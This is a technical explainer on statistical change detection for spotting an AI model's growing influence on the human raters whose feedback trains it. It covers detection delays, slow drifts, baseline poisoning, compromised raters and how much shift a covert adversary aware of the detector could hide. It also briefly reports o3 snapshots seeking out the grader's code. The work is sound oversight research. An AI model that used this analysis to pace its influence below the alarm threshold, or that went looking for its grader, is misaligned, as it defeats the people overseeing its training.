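| Event rate after the change | Lorden's law | Finer formula | Extra delay if γ is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 17,000 | 2,300 | 880 |
| 12% | 4,400 | 1,060 | 280 |
| 15% | 750 | 310 | 55 |
| 20% | 210 | 110 | 15 |

For a rise to 11%, Lorden's law gives a delay longer than the average time between false alarms, so the law is useless in this case. Doubling γ also adds 38% to the delay, compared with only 14% for a rise to 20%.

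### From re-ratings to training updates

To estimate the harm from a delay of 307 re-ratings, the overseer must work out how much training happens during it. Suppose the contractors produce 1,000 ratings every working day, and the developer updates the assistant each evening on that day's ratings. If second raters re-rate 1% of them, the detector gets ten observations a day and needs about 31 working days to raise the alarm. By then, the assistant has been trained on about 31,000 ratings made after the change. About 1,500 more of these are over-favourable than would have been at the normal rate.

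Re-rating more of the stream shortens the delay but brings false alarms closer together in calendar time, because the detector processes its 10,000 observations sooner. The last column of the table shows the delay when the overseer raises γ to keep false alarms 1,000 working days apart.

| Share re-rated | Training updates before the alarm, γ = 10,000 | Shifted ratings in training by then | Working days between false alarms | Updates before the alarm with false alarms 1,000 days apart |
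|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 31,000 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 5% | 6 | 6,100 | 200 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1,500 | 50 | 3 |

Raising the share of feedback that is re-rated from 1% to 5% requires 40 more re-ratings a day and prevents about 22 updates on shifted feedback, with false alarms equally rare. Raising it from 5% to 20% requires another 150 a day and prevents about six more. These are averages, and any one detection delay could easily be half or twice as long. Slow re-rating also adds to the delay. If second raters take two days to return their verdicts, two more updates go through in every case.

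### Many detectors at once

Suppose an overseer runs 100 detectors, each counting a different feature in every re-rated output, and each has an average run length (the mean number of re-ratings before a false alarm) of 10,000. One of them will then raise a false alarm about every 100 re-ratings. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 Shiryaev-Roberts detectors on separate streams, with thresholds that guaranteed each an average run length of at least 8,000. When none of the streams changed, 97% of the simulations still had at least one false alarm within 400 observations.

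Splitting one stream by contractor or topic doesn't cause this problem, because each re-rating goes to only one detector. When detectors share observations, the simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each detector's γ by the number of detectors. Here that would raise γ to 1,000,000 and make false alarms a hundred times rarer. By Lorden's law, it would also add ln 100 / D to the delay, or about 376 re-ratings for a rise from 10% to 15%. The finer formula gives nearly the same increase, from 307 to 678, which more than doubles the delay.

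Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the same tradeoff for shifts of half a noise unit. Ten of the 100 streams changed, and they recorded how long the detectors took to identify eight of them. Adding a correction raised the average time from 61 observations to 104, but it lowered the chance of a false alarm within 400 observations when no stream changed from 97% to 3%.

A less strict method, called e-d-BH, lowers the threshold when several detectors have strong evidence at once. In the simulation, a single detector's evidence had to reach 800,000 to trigger a report on its own, but only 80,000 if ten detectors reached that level together. This cut the time to identify eight of the ten changes to 85 observations. e-d-BH limits the expected proportion of reports that are false, whereas Bonferroni limits the expected number of false reports.

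An overseer who acts on the first alarm needs an error guarantee that holds at that moment. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an older method that keeps the expected share of false reports at 5% at any time chosen in advance. When nothing changed, it still raised an alarm in 91% of runs. If nothing ever changes, any detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. For example, an overseer who allows an error of 0.05/400 per observation keeps the expected share of false reports below 5% whenever monitoring stops within 400 observations.

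If the overseer only needs to know that something has changed, pooling the streams may be faster. Averaging 100 equally noisy streams cuts the noise to a tenth. If m of them shift by δ, the average shifts by mδ/100, which is mδ/10 in units of its own noise. This exceeds δ, so a detector on the average is quicker than separate detectors, only when more than about ten streams change. With K streams, the cutoff is roughly √K. A Bonferroni correction lowers it slightly because it slows the separate detectors.

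Halme and Koivunen compared six more elaborate detectors on 100 streams. They varied the number of changed streams from 1 to 100 while keeping the total evidence per round the same. Detectors that assume few streams are affected were the fastest when only one changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed. They also describe adding up the S values of separate CUSUMs and comparing the total with one threshold. This works well even when the streams change at different times, as they might if an assistant's habits wore down some contractors before others.

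In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison, pooled methods usually raised the alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed, because each changed stream added evidence for the same conclusion. But pooled methods don't show which streams changed. To name a particular contractor, the overseer needs enough evidence from that contractor's own ratings.

### Choosing γ

Shiryaev's classical objective adds the probability of a false alarm to the average delay multiplied by a price. An overseer who monitors continuously can use money instead. Let C be the cost of investigating a false alarm, c the cost of one more re-rating's delay, and N the average number of re-ratings between real shifts. False alarms then cost C/γ per re-rating, and delays cost c × delay / N. Because the delay grows by about 1/D for each unit of ln γ, the total is smallest when

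γ ≈ C × N × D / c

The overseer can apply this in five steps:

1. Choose the smallest shift worth catching and calculate D.
2. Estimate C from the staff time an investigation takes and any training it holds up.
3. Estimate c from the number of ratings that enter training per re-rating and the cost of replacing them or repairing their effects.
4. Make a rough guess at N and calculate γ.
5. Convert γ into working days, and raise it if the team couldn't investigate that often.

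Suppose second raters re-rate 5% of the 1,000 daily ratings, and an investigation costs $3,000. For each re-rating that detection is delayed, 20 more ratings enter training, and replacing them at $2 each costs $40. The overseer guesses that a real shift comes once every two years, or every 25,000 re-ratings. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the best γ is then 3,000 × 25,000 × 0.01224 / 40, or about 23,000. The table compares the yearly cost of this γ with the cost of some other values.

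| γ | Working days between false alarms | Delay in re-ratings | False alarms per year | Delay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 143 | $37,500 | $2,900 | $40,400 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 307 | $3,750 | $6,100 | $9,900 |
| 23,000 | 460 | 372 | $1,600 | $7,400 | $9,100 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 490 | $400 | $9,800 | $10,200 |

The total hardly changes as γ goes from 10,000 to 100,000, so rough estimates are good enough, even for N, which is mostly guesswork. If real shifts were four times as common, the best γ would be about 5,700, but keeping it at 23,000 would put the total only about 13% above its minimum. Setting γ far too low is the more harmful mistake in this example, and it could do further harm if the team stopped taking alarms seriously.

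The calculation assigns the same penalty to every re-rating of delay. But influence may compound if training on inflated ratings makes the assistant better at getting them. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM, due to H. Vincent Poor, for penalties that grow exponentially with delay. After every observation, it adds the penalty's growth rate to S. If the penalty doubled every 500 re-ratings, that rate would be ln 2 / 500, or 0.0014. The method fails for rates above 0.0109, because S would then climb even when nothing had changed. The original calculation also takes the size of the shift as given, although a system that knew γ could choose its shift accordingly.

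Once the overseer has chosen γ, the finer formula gives a starting value for h, which is 5.55 for γ = 23,000. Simulation can then correct this value for overshoot. Past re-ratings from a period the overseer trusts are better than simulation because they also contain any dependence in the real stream. Mousavi and Reynolds found that a correlation of only 0.1 between successive observations cut their CUSUM's average run length from 29,249 to 12,661. The second rater in the earlier example, who checks more closely after catching an inflated mark, produces dependence of the same strength.

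## Slow drifts and moving baselines

The delays calculated so far apply only to a shift that arrives all at once and then stays the same size. Training is more likely to produce a shift that grows gradually, because each update changes the system only a little. The first shifted ratings give almost no evidence of a shift, and an overseer who keeps updating the baseline to match recent ratings may never notice the later ones.

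### The delay for a steady rise

Suppose the mean of the monitored quantity rises by c noise units with every observation. After i observations the shift is ci, and for normally distributed scores such an observation adds (ci)²/2 to the evidence on average. Over n observations this comes to

total evidence ≈ c²n³/6

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about the time this total takes to reach ln γ. Lorden's law is the special case in which every observation adds the same amount. For a steady rise, the delay is

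n ≈ (6 ln γ / c²)^(1/3)

With c = 0.0001 and γ = 10,000, n is about 1,770, and by then the shift has reached 0.18 noise units. In the re-rating example, the rate of over-favourable ratings would have risen from 10% to about 15%. By a similar estimate, a sudden jump to that level would take a third as long to detect.

Halving the drift speed lengthens the delay by 59%, but the shift at the time of the alarm is only 21% smaller. A higher threshold adds little delay, since doubling γ adds 43 observations to the 1,770.

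More re-rating shortens the detection delay less for a slow drift than for a jump. Suppose the drift is 0.001 noise units per working day. At ten re-ratings a day, that is 0.0001 per re-rating, and detection takes about 177 working days. At 50 a day, the drift per re-rating is a fifth as large, and detection takes about 109 working days if the overseer raises γ to 50,000 to keep false alarms 1,000 working days apart. For the jump from 10% to 15%, the same increase in re-rating cut the delay from 31 days to nine.

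An ordinary CUSUM can store its evidence in one number because the evidence in each rating doesn't depend on when the change began. With a gradual drift, the starting point matters because the expected score is higher the longer ago the drift began. Liang and colleagues therefore recalculate the evidence for every possible starting point within a recent window. The window must be at least as long as the expected delay, about 1,800 observations in the example. If the rate of growth is unknown, their detector also estimates it from the data, as GLR does for the size of a jump.

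### Standard charts on a ramp

The cube-root formula is a first-order estimate for a detector that is given the slope. Ordinary charts can detect a drift sooner than it predicts. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists published results for three CUSUMs that average about 1,730 observations between false alarms. For a drift of 0.001 noise units per observation, the formula gives a delay of 355 observations. The CUSUMs, designed for jumps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 noise units, took 231, 275 and 317 on average. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reports delays of 215 to 297 for exponentially weighted averages with the same average time between false alarms. Like Lorden's law, the formula overestimates the delay because it sets the threshold at ln γ, which is higher than necessary.

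These results also improve the estimate for the first example. Averaging its observations in groups of four or five gives nearly the same problem, with a drift of about 0.001 per group and about 2,150 groups between false alarms. A CUSUM designed for a jump of about 0.23 noise units should therefore need roughly 1,100 observations, not 1,770.

The best chart depends on the speed of the drift. The table shows published average times to an alarm for three weighted averages, each with 500 observations between false alarms. A smaller λ gives a longer memory.

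| Drift per observation (noise units) | λ = 0.676 | λ = 0.242 | λ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The chart with the longest memory is best for slow drifts and worst for the fastest. In the first row, even the best chart takes 424 observations to raise an alarm, compared with 500 when there is no drift, so an alarm is very weak evidence of drift. An overseer looking for drifts this slow needs a much larger γ.

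Influence may also level off, for instance once the contractors are as lenient as they will get. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, studied shifts that change over time and then settle. They found that when false alarms are very rare, the detection delay depends on the final level and hardly at all on the path to it. A CUSUM's delay grows in proportion to its threshold if the final level is above half the design shift, but exponentially with the threshold if it is below half. At a quarter of the design shift, the delay grows roughly as the square root of γ, the mean time between false alarms, so making false alarms 100 times rarer makes detection about ten times slower.

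In one of their simulations, the shift settled at 0.125 noise units and the charts averaged 870 observations between false alarms. A CUSUM designed for a jump of one noise unit took 325 observations to detect the shift, while a related chart designed for a shift that settles at 0.25 took 184. This is another reason to set the design shift near the smallest change worth catching.

The start of a gradual change is also hard to date. In an example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two standard methods each detected a single change, near the midpoint of a gradual transition. An overseer who removed only the ratings given after that date would leave roughly the first half of the transition in the training data.

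### A baseline that follows the drift

All these calculations compare new ratings with a fixed normal level. Many monitors instead update that level from recent data so that they don't keep raising alarms about old changes. If ratings drift slowly, the normal level can move with them so closely that the monitor never raises an alarm.

Suppose the overseer compares the average of the latest 500 ratings with the average of the 500 before them. The centres of the two windows are 500 ratings apart, so if the mean rises by 0.0001 noise units per rating, the difference settles at 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 noise units and stays there however long the drift continues. The table compares this with a fixed baseline taken before the drift began.

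| Ratings since the drift began | True shift | Latest 500 minus previous 500 | Latest 500 minus frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.975 |

The difference between two windows of 500 has a standard error of 0.063, so the drift shifts that difference by a constant 0.8 standard errors. With an alarm limit of three standard errors, each check has about a 1.4% chance of an alarm, up from 0.13% without drift. The overseer would get a few more alarms than expected, and each would look like an isolated fluke.

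The visible difference between the windows is the drift per rating multiplied by the lag between them, so a longer lag makes the drift easier to detect. If the older window lies 5,000 ratings back, the same drift produces a difference of 0.5, or eight standard errors. A baseline kept as an exponentially weighted average has a lag of about 1/λ, and one recalculated after every training round has a lag of roughly one round.

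### Slow poisoning of adaptive detectors

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Because traffic changes, these systems keep retraining on recent data, some of which an attacker can supply. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues, in which moderate amounts of such "poisoned" data greatly improved an attacker's chance of escaping detection. Poisoning had little effect on their proposed defence, Antidote, which models normal traffic using robust statistics that limit the influence of unusual data points. This defence works better against a few extreme data points than against a drift that raises every rating slightly, because such a drift moves the median as much as the mean.

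*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can move a simple detector, which averages its training data and flags anything further than a set radius from that average. If the detector keeps all past data, each new point has less influence than the last, and *i* poisoned points can move the average by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii, where *n* is the number of original points. If it keeps only *n* points at a time, the limit is *i*/*n* radii. With *n* = 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes about 19,000 poisoned points if the detector keeps all past data and 3,000 if it keeps only the 1,000. Keeping all past data is more secure, but it also makes the detector adjust more slowly to harmless changes.

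Kloft and Laskov's most useful defence caps the attacker's share of the baseline data. If that share is at most s, the average can move by no more than s/(1 − s) radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii. They also consider a detector that monitors its own false alarm rate and, when the rate exceeds a limit, returns to a saved safe state and stops updating for a while.

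In a feedback stream, the system being trained usually writes every output that contractors rate, so its share of a baseline built from those ratings is 100% and the cap gives no protection. To limit that share, the overseer has to build the baseline partly from ratings the system can't affect, such as those of unexposed raters. The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the detector and chooses the worst possible data. This is a sensible worst case for a system that plans its influence, but it is pessimistic for blind selection.

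### What a fixed baseline gets wrong

A frozen baseline catches the slow drift in the table, but it also reacts to everything else that changes. New guidelines may require contractors to mark untested code lower, a stricter second rater may join, or the assistant may get harder work.

Suppose ratings are over-favourable for 5% of simple tasks and 20% of complex ones. If two-thirds of the tasks are simple, the overall rate is 10%. If customers start sending equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 12.5%, even though raters have not become easier to persuade. A detector with a frozen baseline of 10% will eventually raise an alarm. A moving baseline would adjust to the change within weeks, but it would adjust just as quickly to an equally large rise caused by manipulation.

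The overseer can measure some of these causes and adjust for them. In this example, the CUSUM can use a normal rate of 5% for each simple task and 20% for each complex one, so that a change in the mix leaves its average drift below zero. The adjustment is safe only if the system didn't cause the change in mix. If the system's long answers drive strict contractors away, adjusting for who does the rating removes the effect the overseer is looking for. The overseer should therefore also monitor the mix.

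### Frozen and moving baselines together

Running both kinds of comparison is a workable compromise. A sudden jump sets off both detectors, whereas a slow drift sets off only the one with the frozen baseline. When only that detector goes off, the overseer should check whether known changes in guidelines, raters or tasks explain the rise. If they don't, the overseer should investigate it as possible influence.

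The frozen baseline will sometimes need replacing. Any replacement should be a documented decision that records the reason, the person responsible and the size of the change. When new guidelines arrive, for instance, contractors can mark the same anchor items under the old and new versions, in random order. If the new guidelines lower the marks by 0.10 noise units and the stream has fallen by only 0.04, the baseline should move down by the full 0.10. The stream is then 0.06 above the new baseline, and that difference still needs an explanation.

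Small baseline resets can add up to a large drift. If four resets each accept an unexplained rise of 0.05 noise units, together they hide a rise of 0.20, even though each looked harmless. The overseer should therefore keep the original baseline and compare every new one with both the original and the previous one.

### Several time scales at once

The overseer can run a detector with a short memory, which catches jumps quickly, alongside one with a long memory, which catches slow drifts. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) proposes this as a defence for software that detects attacks on industrial plants. One model reads short sequences of sensor data and another reads long ones. Either can raise the alarm, so an attacker has to mislead both at once. In the paper's tests, lengthening a single model's sequences also made poisoning harder and cut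 the overall detection score by only 2–4%.

For a feedback stream, three detectors might compare the latest 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ratings with the frozen baseline. By the cube-root formula, a Bonferroni correction for three detectors adds only about 4% to the delay in detecting the slow ramp. Three moving baselines with short lags would be much less useful, because a slow enough drift could go undetected against all of them.

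E-detectors can combine time scales by splitting each bet among several stakes. Shin and colleagues point out that their false-alarm guarantee assumes nothing about the data after a change, so it holds whether the change is sudden or gradual. But their results on detection delay typically assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it.

### Baselines from few ratings

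A frozen baseline is only as accurate as the ratings used to estimate it. Suppose the true rate of over-favourable ratings is 10%, and the overseer estimates it from 200 re-ratings. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the estimate will be off by two points or more about 40% of the time.

An estimate of 8% makes false alarms much more common. If the overseer builds a CUSUM for a rise from 8% to 13% and sets its threshold to average 10,000 re-ratings between false alarms, they actually occur about every 1,100 re-ratings. An estimate of 12% makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. A CUSUM for a rise from 12% to 17% takes about 730 re-ratings to detect a true rate of 15%, compared with roughly 300 for one with the right baseline.

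If the estimate is 7.5% or less, which happens about one time in seven, S climbs on average even when nothing is wrong. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) includes a simulated run of this kind and notes that only a very large threshold can then keep false alarms rare. Collecting more baseline data is a better remedy. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes 3,600 re-ratings.

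The damage also depends on the type of chart. CUSUMs and weighted averages have similar false alarm behaviour when the normal level is known, but *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* finds that the similarity disappears when the level is estimated. The overseer should therefore simulate the chart in use, including the uncertainty in its baseline.

### Detecting change without a baseline

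Some detectors avoid a separate baseline by comparing early ratings with recent ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) starts from a confidence sequence, a range for the unknown mean that is recalculated after every rating. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these ranges contain the true mean.

The detector calculates one such sequence forwards from the first rating. After each new rating, it calculates another backwards from the newest. It raises an alarm as soon as a range based on early ratings does not overlap a range based on recent ones. If nothing changes, the average number of ratings before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, which is about 10,000 when α = 1/20,000.

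In one simulated run, the mean rose by 0.4 noise units after observation 800, and the alarm came 464 observations later. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. With α = 1/20,000, the ranges for a shift of 0.16 noise units separate only when there are about 5,000 ratings before the change and another 5,000 after it. If the baseline is known, Lorden's law gives a delay of about 720 ratings for the same 0.16 shift.

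For slow drifts, the method has an advantage over a rolling window because it always keeps the earliest ratings in the comparison. The lag between the earliest and latest ratings grows as monitoring continues, and drifted ratings never replace the original baseline. However, Shekhar and Ramdas prove their delay bounds only for a single jump, and a harmless drift in the raters would also set off the detector.

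### Influence that began before monitoring

Starting the monitor late can distort any of these comparisons. Suppose the mean had already been rising by 0.0001 noise units per rating for 2,000 ratings before monitoring began. The overseer would treat a mean that is already 0.20 too high as normal. By the cube-root formula, the alarm would come 1,770 ratings later, when the mean appears to have risen by 0.18 but has really risen by 0.38. If the drift had stopped before monitoring began, the monitor would have no change to detect.

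The best protection is to measure the baseline before contractors see the system's work, by having them mark anchor items and a sample of human-written programs. If training has already started, the overseer can instead compare the contractors with raters who haven't seen the system's work, using enough people in each group to average out ordinary differences in how strictly they mark.

The overseer can also choose the normal level instead of estimating it. Shin and colleagues did this for the basketball team, whose past results varied too much to provide a reliable threshold. For blind re-ratings, the overseer might decide that a rate of up to 12% is tolerable and build the detector around that limit. The detector can then test whether the rate is too high, even if it was too high from the first day. This works only while the second raters resist the system's influence.

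## How much influence can stay hidden

A system that understood its overseer's detector could keep its influence small enough to be mistaken for noise. No detector rules this out, but the overseer can calculate how much influence the system could exert before triggering an alarm. The usual measure is accumulated influence, the size of the shift multiplied by the number of observations it affects before detection. A shift of 0.1 noise units that lasts 600 observations adds up to 60 noise units.

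In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) study an adversary that introduces a lasting shift while an overseer uses CUSUM to detect it. The adversary knows γ, the mean number of observations between false alarms, and chooses the size of the shift based on it. Their 2026 paper extends the analysis from a continuous signal to separate observations such as ratings.

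### Three regimes

The outcome depends on γD, the average evidence that the shift produces over a period as long as γ, the time between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues find three cases as γ grows and the adversary shrinks its shift in response. The formulas below are for small shifts in the average of normally distributed scores.

| What happens to γD | Average detection delay |
|---|---|
| It grows without limit | About ln(γD)/D, a shrinking fraction of γ |
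| It settles at a fixed value | A fixed fraction of γ |
| It shrinks to zero | About γ, as if nothing had changed |

They call the adversary covert in the last two cases because the detection delay is then of the same order as the time between false alarms.

By Lorden's law, making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only ln 100 / D to the delay in detecting a shift of fixed size, where D is the average evidence each observation provides once the shift has begun. A covert adversary removes this advantage by shrinking D as γ, the average number of observations between false alarms, grows. Suppose it keeps γD at 0.5. Over γ observations, the shift then raises the expected sum of the evidence from −0.5 to +0.5, while chance alone typically moves the sum by about 1 in either direction. Increasing γ doesn't help, because each observation then provides proportionally less evidence, so the delay grows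 in proportion to γ.

### The square-root law

For a shift of μ noise units in normally distributed scores, D is μ²/2. The finer formulas used earlier for γ and the delay are exact in continuous time, because there is no overshoot. With γ = 10,000 and a shift of 0.03, these formulas give a threshold h of about 2.02 and a delay of 2,556 observations. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts.

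| Shift (noise units) | γD | Delay | Delay as a share of γ | Accumulated influence (noise units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 49 | 0.5% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 605 | 6% | 61 |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 2,556 | 26% | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5,636 | 56% | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 9,365 | 94% | 9 |

As the shift μ gets smaller, accumulated influence (the last column) rises and then falls. It rises at first because halving a fairly large shift more than doubles the delay. It eventually falls because the delay can never exceed γ, which limits accumulated influence to μγ. Influence is therefore roughly proportional to 1/μ for fairly large shifts and to μγ for very small ones. The two are equal when μ is about 1/√γ, and influence is then of order √γ.

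The exact formulas also give the constants. Accumulated influence is greatest when

3 − h = (2h + 3)e^(−h)

which gives h ≈ 2.15 for every γ. The worst shift is then 3.3/√γ, the delay is 0.23γ and the accumulated influence is 0.77√γ. For γ = 10,000, these are a shift of 0.033 noise units, a delay of about 2,330 observations and an influence of 77 noise units. If over-favourable ratings normally make up 10% of re-ratings, a shift of this size raises them to about 11%.

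Raising γ therefore does more harm than it appeared to for shifts of fixed size. Raising it from 10,000 to 40,000 adds only 11 observations to the detection delay for a shift of 0.5 noise units, but it doubles the worst-case hidden influence from 77 to 154.

The figure of 77 also covers only the period up to the first alarm. If an overseer investigates, finds nothing and restarts the detector, the influence can continue. At the worst shift, alarms come at about four times the expected false-alarm rate, so repeated unexplained alarms are evidence of influence.

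### When the detector doesn't know the shift

These formulas assume that the overseer designed CUSUM for the exact shift the adversary chose, but a real overseer has to choose the design shift first. The same continuous-time model, again with γ = 10,000, shows what happens when the two shifts differ.

| Design shift | Most influence any lasting shift can accumulate | Influence accumulated by a shift of 0.5 |
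|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 185 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 43 |
| 0.033 | 77 | 66 |

A detector designed for a shift of half a noise unit allows more than twice as much hidden influence as necessary. Designing it for a shift of 3.3/√γ limits the worst-case hidden influence to 77, whatever lasting shift the adversary picks. That detector is slower to catch large shifts, so it makes sense to run a second detector for those.

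A detector this sensitive also needs a very accurate baseline, because an estimate more than about 0.017 noise units too low makes S climb even when nothing is wrong. Reducing the baseline's standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 ratings. Many overseers won't have that many from a period they trust, so the influence that can stay hidden from them is greater than 77.

### How far a trained model fits the assumptions

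Ramtin and colleagues give their adversary exact knowledge of γ, but it would do nearly as well with a rough guess. A shift of 0.1 would give the adversary the most influence if γ were about 1,100, and a shift of 0.01 would if γ were about 109,000. When the true γ is 10,000, these shifts still accumulate 61 and 56 noise units. An adversary whose guess is wrong by a factor of ten therefore loses only about a quarter of its influence, so keeping γ secret gives the overseer little protection.

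The adversary also sets the average score precisely. A language model can't do this, because it affects ratings only through its outputs and usually doesn't know how noisy the ratings are. But shifts of about the worst size can occur without precise control. The chatbot that manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded it could have raised overall approval by at most 0.04 noise units. Eight weeks of covert political argument moved opinion by 0.034.

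Training could produce such a shift without the model planning it, but the shift would probably grow. Outputs with more influence get higher scores, so training keeps increasing the influence until it is detectable, as in Wang's experiment with a fixed judge. The shift might stay small if only a few raters are susceptible, or if the developer discards every version of the model that sets off an alarm, which leaves only versions the detector misses.

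A system that plans would have the same problem. To stay covert, it would have to keep producing outputs that score lower than its best, while training rewarded any increase in score. It would also have to know that a monitor exists. Both are possible, given that snapshots of OpenAI's o3 sometimes looked for the grader or read its code. But no experiment described so far shows a model keeping its influence at a chosen level to avoid detection. For now, the √γ law is best treated as a worst-case assumption.

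The law also assumes independent observations, and the worst-case hidden influence grows if they are positively correlated. In the earlier example of ten re-ratings per sitting with a correlation of 0.1, each sitting's average is 38% noisier than it would be with independent ratings. If the overseer raises the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, the worst-case hidden influence also rises by 38%, from 77 to 106 noise units.

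The law covers only lasting shifts. CUSUM is weaker against influence that comes and goes, as *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out.

### When some of the raters are compromised

So far, all the measurements have been honest. An adversary that controls some of them can do more without being detected. Engineers call this problem Byzantine change detection. Several sensors report to a centre, and an adversary controls an unknown few of them.

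Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, show that a single compromised sensor can ruin a CUSUM that adds up the evidence from all sensors. The compromised sensor constantly reports strong signs of a change. The centre has to raise its threshold to limit false alarms, which makes real changes slow to detect. With nine sensors, their bounds imply that the worst-case delay is at least 36% of the time between false alarms, whatever the threshold. The delay therefore grows linearly with the time between false alarms instead of logarithmically, even for large shifts.

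Requiring sensors to agree makes the detection delay logarithmic again. In Bayraktar and Lai's simplest scheme, each sensor runs its own CUSUM and the centre waits for a second sensor to raise an alarm. A single compromised sensor can then neither cause an alarm alone nor prevent one. The delay is longer, though, because no detector uses the combined evidence. With nine sensors and very rare false alarms, it is at most 16 times what eight sensors known to be uncompromised would achieve. Pooling the sensors in three groups of three, and waiting for two groups to agree, lowers that bound to 5.3 times. Two groups wouldn't be enough, because the compromised sensor could block alarms if both groups had to agree, and cause false alarms if either group could raise one alone.

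*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) extends this to several compromised sensors, if the centre knows the maximum number that could be compromised. One of its rules leaves out that many of the highest S values and adds up the rest, so a sensor that constantly reports a change has little effect. In simulations with one compromised sensor, this rule did better than waiting for a second alarm when there were many honest sensors, but worse when there were only two.

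The best achievable delay has a simple form. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, prove that for a fixed shift and very rare false alarms it is

delay ≈ ln γ / ((honest − compromised) × D)

Each compromised sensor can cancel out one honest sensor by sending data that look changed before the change and unchanged after it. Huang and colleagues also show that the sensors can reach this limit by sending yes-or-no reports instead of their full data.

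Suppose an overseer has ten second raters, each re-rating a separate sample, and the system has compromised two of them. The formula gives 8 − 2 = 6 effective raters, so detection takes 67% longer than with ten honest ones. If five are compromised, no rule can guarantee detection. An overseer should therefore run a separate CUSUM for each second rater and require at least two to agree, or more if more raters might be compromised.

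In practice, a compromised rater is more likely to have been persuaded than to be lying. A persuaded rater fails to notice inflated ratings, so she adds no evidence but doesn't cancel anyone else's, which is milder than the worst case in the formula. The assumption of an honest majority is harder to defend, because whatever persuades one rater may persuade most of them. If the second raters are nine judge models as alike as the ones in Kohli's study, one shared weakness could cause more than half of them to err at once, and requiring agreement would then make detection less likely.

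### Ways to lower the bound

The worst-case hidden influence is 0.77 × σ × √γ, in the units of the original marks. The overseer can reduce σ, reduce γ, or limit what the hidden influence does to the model.

Halving the noise in the scores, σ, halves the bound on hidden influence without adding false alarms. Adjusting for who gave each rating is an easy first step. In Zhang and Esposito's interview data, differences between trainers explained about 15% of the variance in scores, so removing them would cut σ by about 8%. For anchor items, tracking the gap between score and label can reduce σ more.

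Averaging two ratings of each output lowers σ by 29% if the raters' errors are independent, but by only 17% if the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's judges. Averaging the ratings of all nine of his judges would lower σ by about a third.

Re-rating more of the data reduces how much influence can stay hidden. The bound covers only the observations the detector sees, so if second raters check 1% of the ratings, a hidden influence of 77 noise units among the re-ratings corresponds to about 7,700 in the training data. Checking 4% halves this total, even after the overseer raises γ to keep false alarms equally rare in calendar time. In general, the total is inversely proportional to the square root of the share checked.

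**Lowering γ** enough to halve the bound quadruples the number of false alarms, but this can be worthwhile. In the earlier cost example, the best γ was about 23,000 for a shift of fixed size. If the system instead picks the shift with the most hidden influence, the delay is 0.23γ and the best γ drops to about 2,800. At 50 re-ratings a day, that means a false alarm every 57 working days instead of every 460. The right choice depends on whether the overseer is more worried about blind selection or a planning system.

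**Random deep audits.** Suppose each working day has a 1 in 25 chance of a thorough audit, and an audit finds the worst-case shift 80% of the time. The influence then lasts 31 working days on average, compared with 47 for CUSUM with γ = 10,000 and 50 re-ratings a day. The timing should be random because a planning system could behave well on dates it could predict. Auditors also need to rate each output more precisely than in ordinary re-rating, because with a limit of three standard errors, finding a shift of 0.033 noise units 80% of the time takes about 13,500 ordinary re-ratings. If they could cut the noise per output to a fifth, for instance by having many people rate each one, about 540 outputs would be enough.

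The developer can limit how far one batch of feedback moves the model. If a day's feedback can make any behaviour at most 0.1 percentage points more common, then 47 days of hidden influence can add at most 4.7 points. The limit doesn't reduce the model's influence on ratings, and it slows useful learning just as much.

The developer can also try to remove the reward for influence of any size. In the decoupled feedback scheme of Uesato and colleagues, the agent takes one action and asks the supervisor for feedback on another, which it samples independently.

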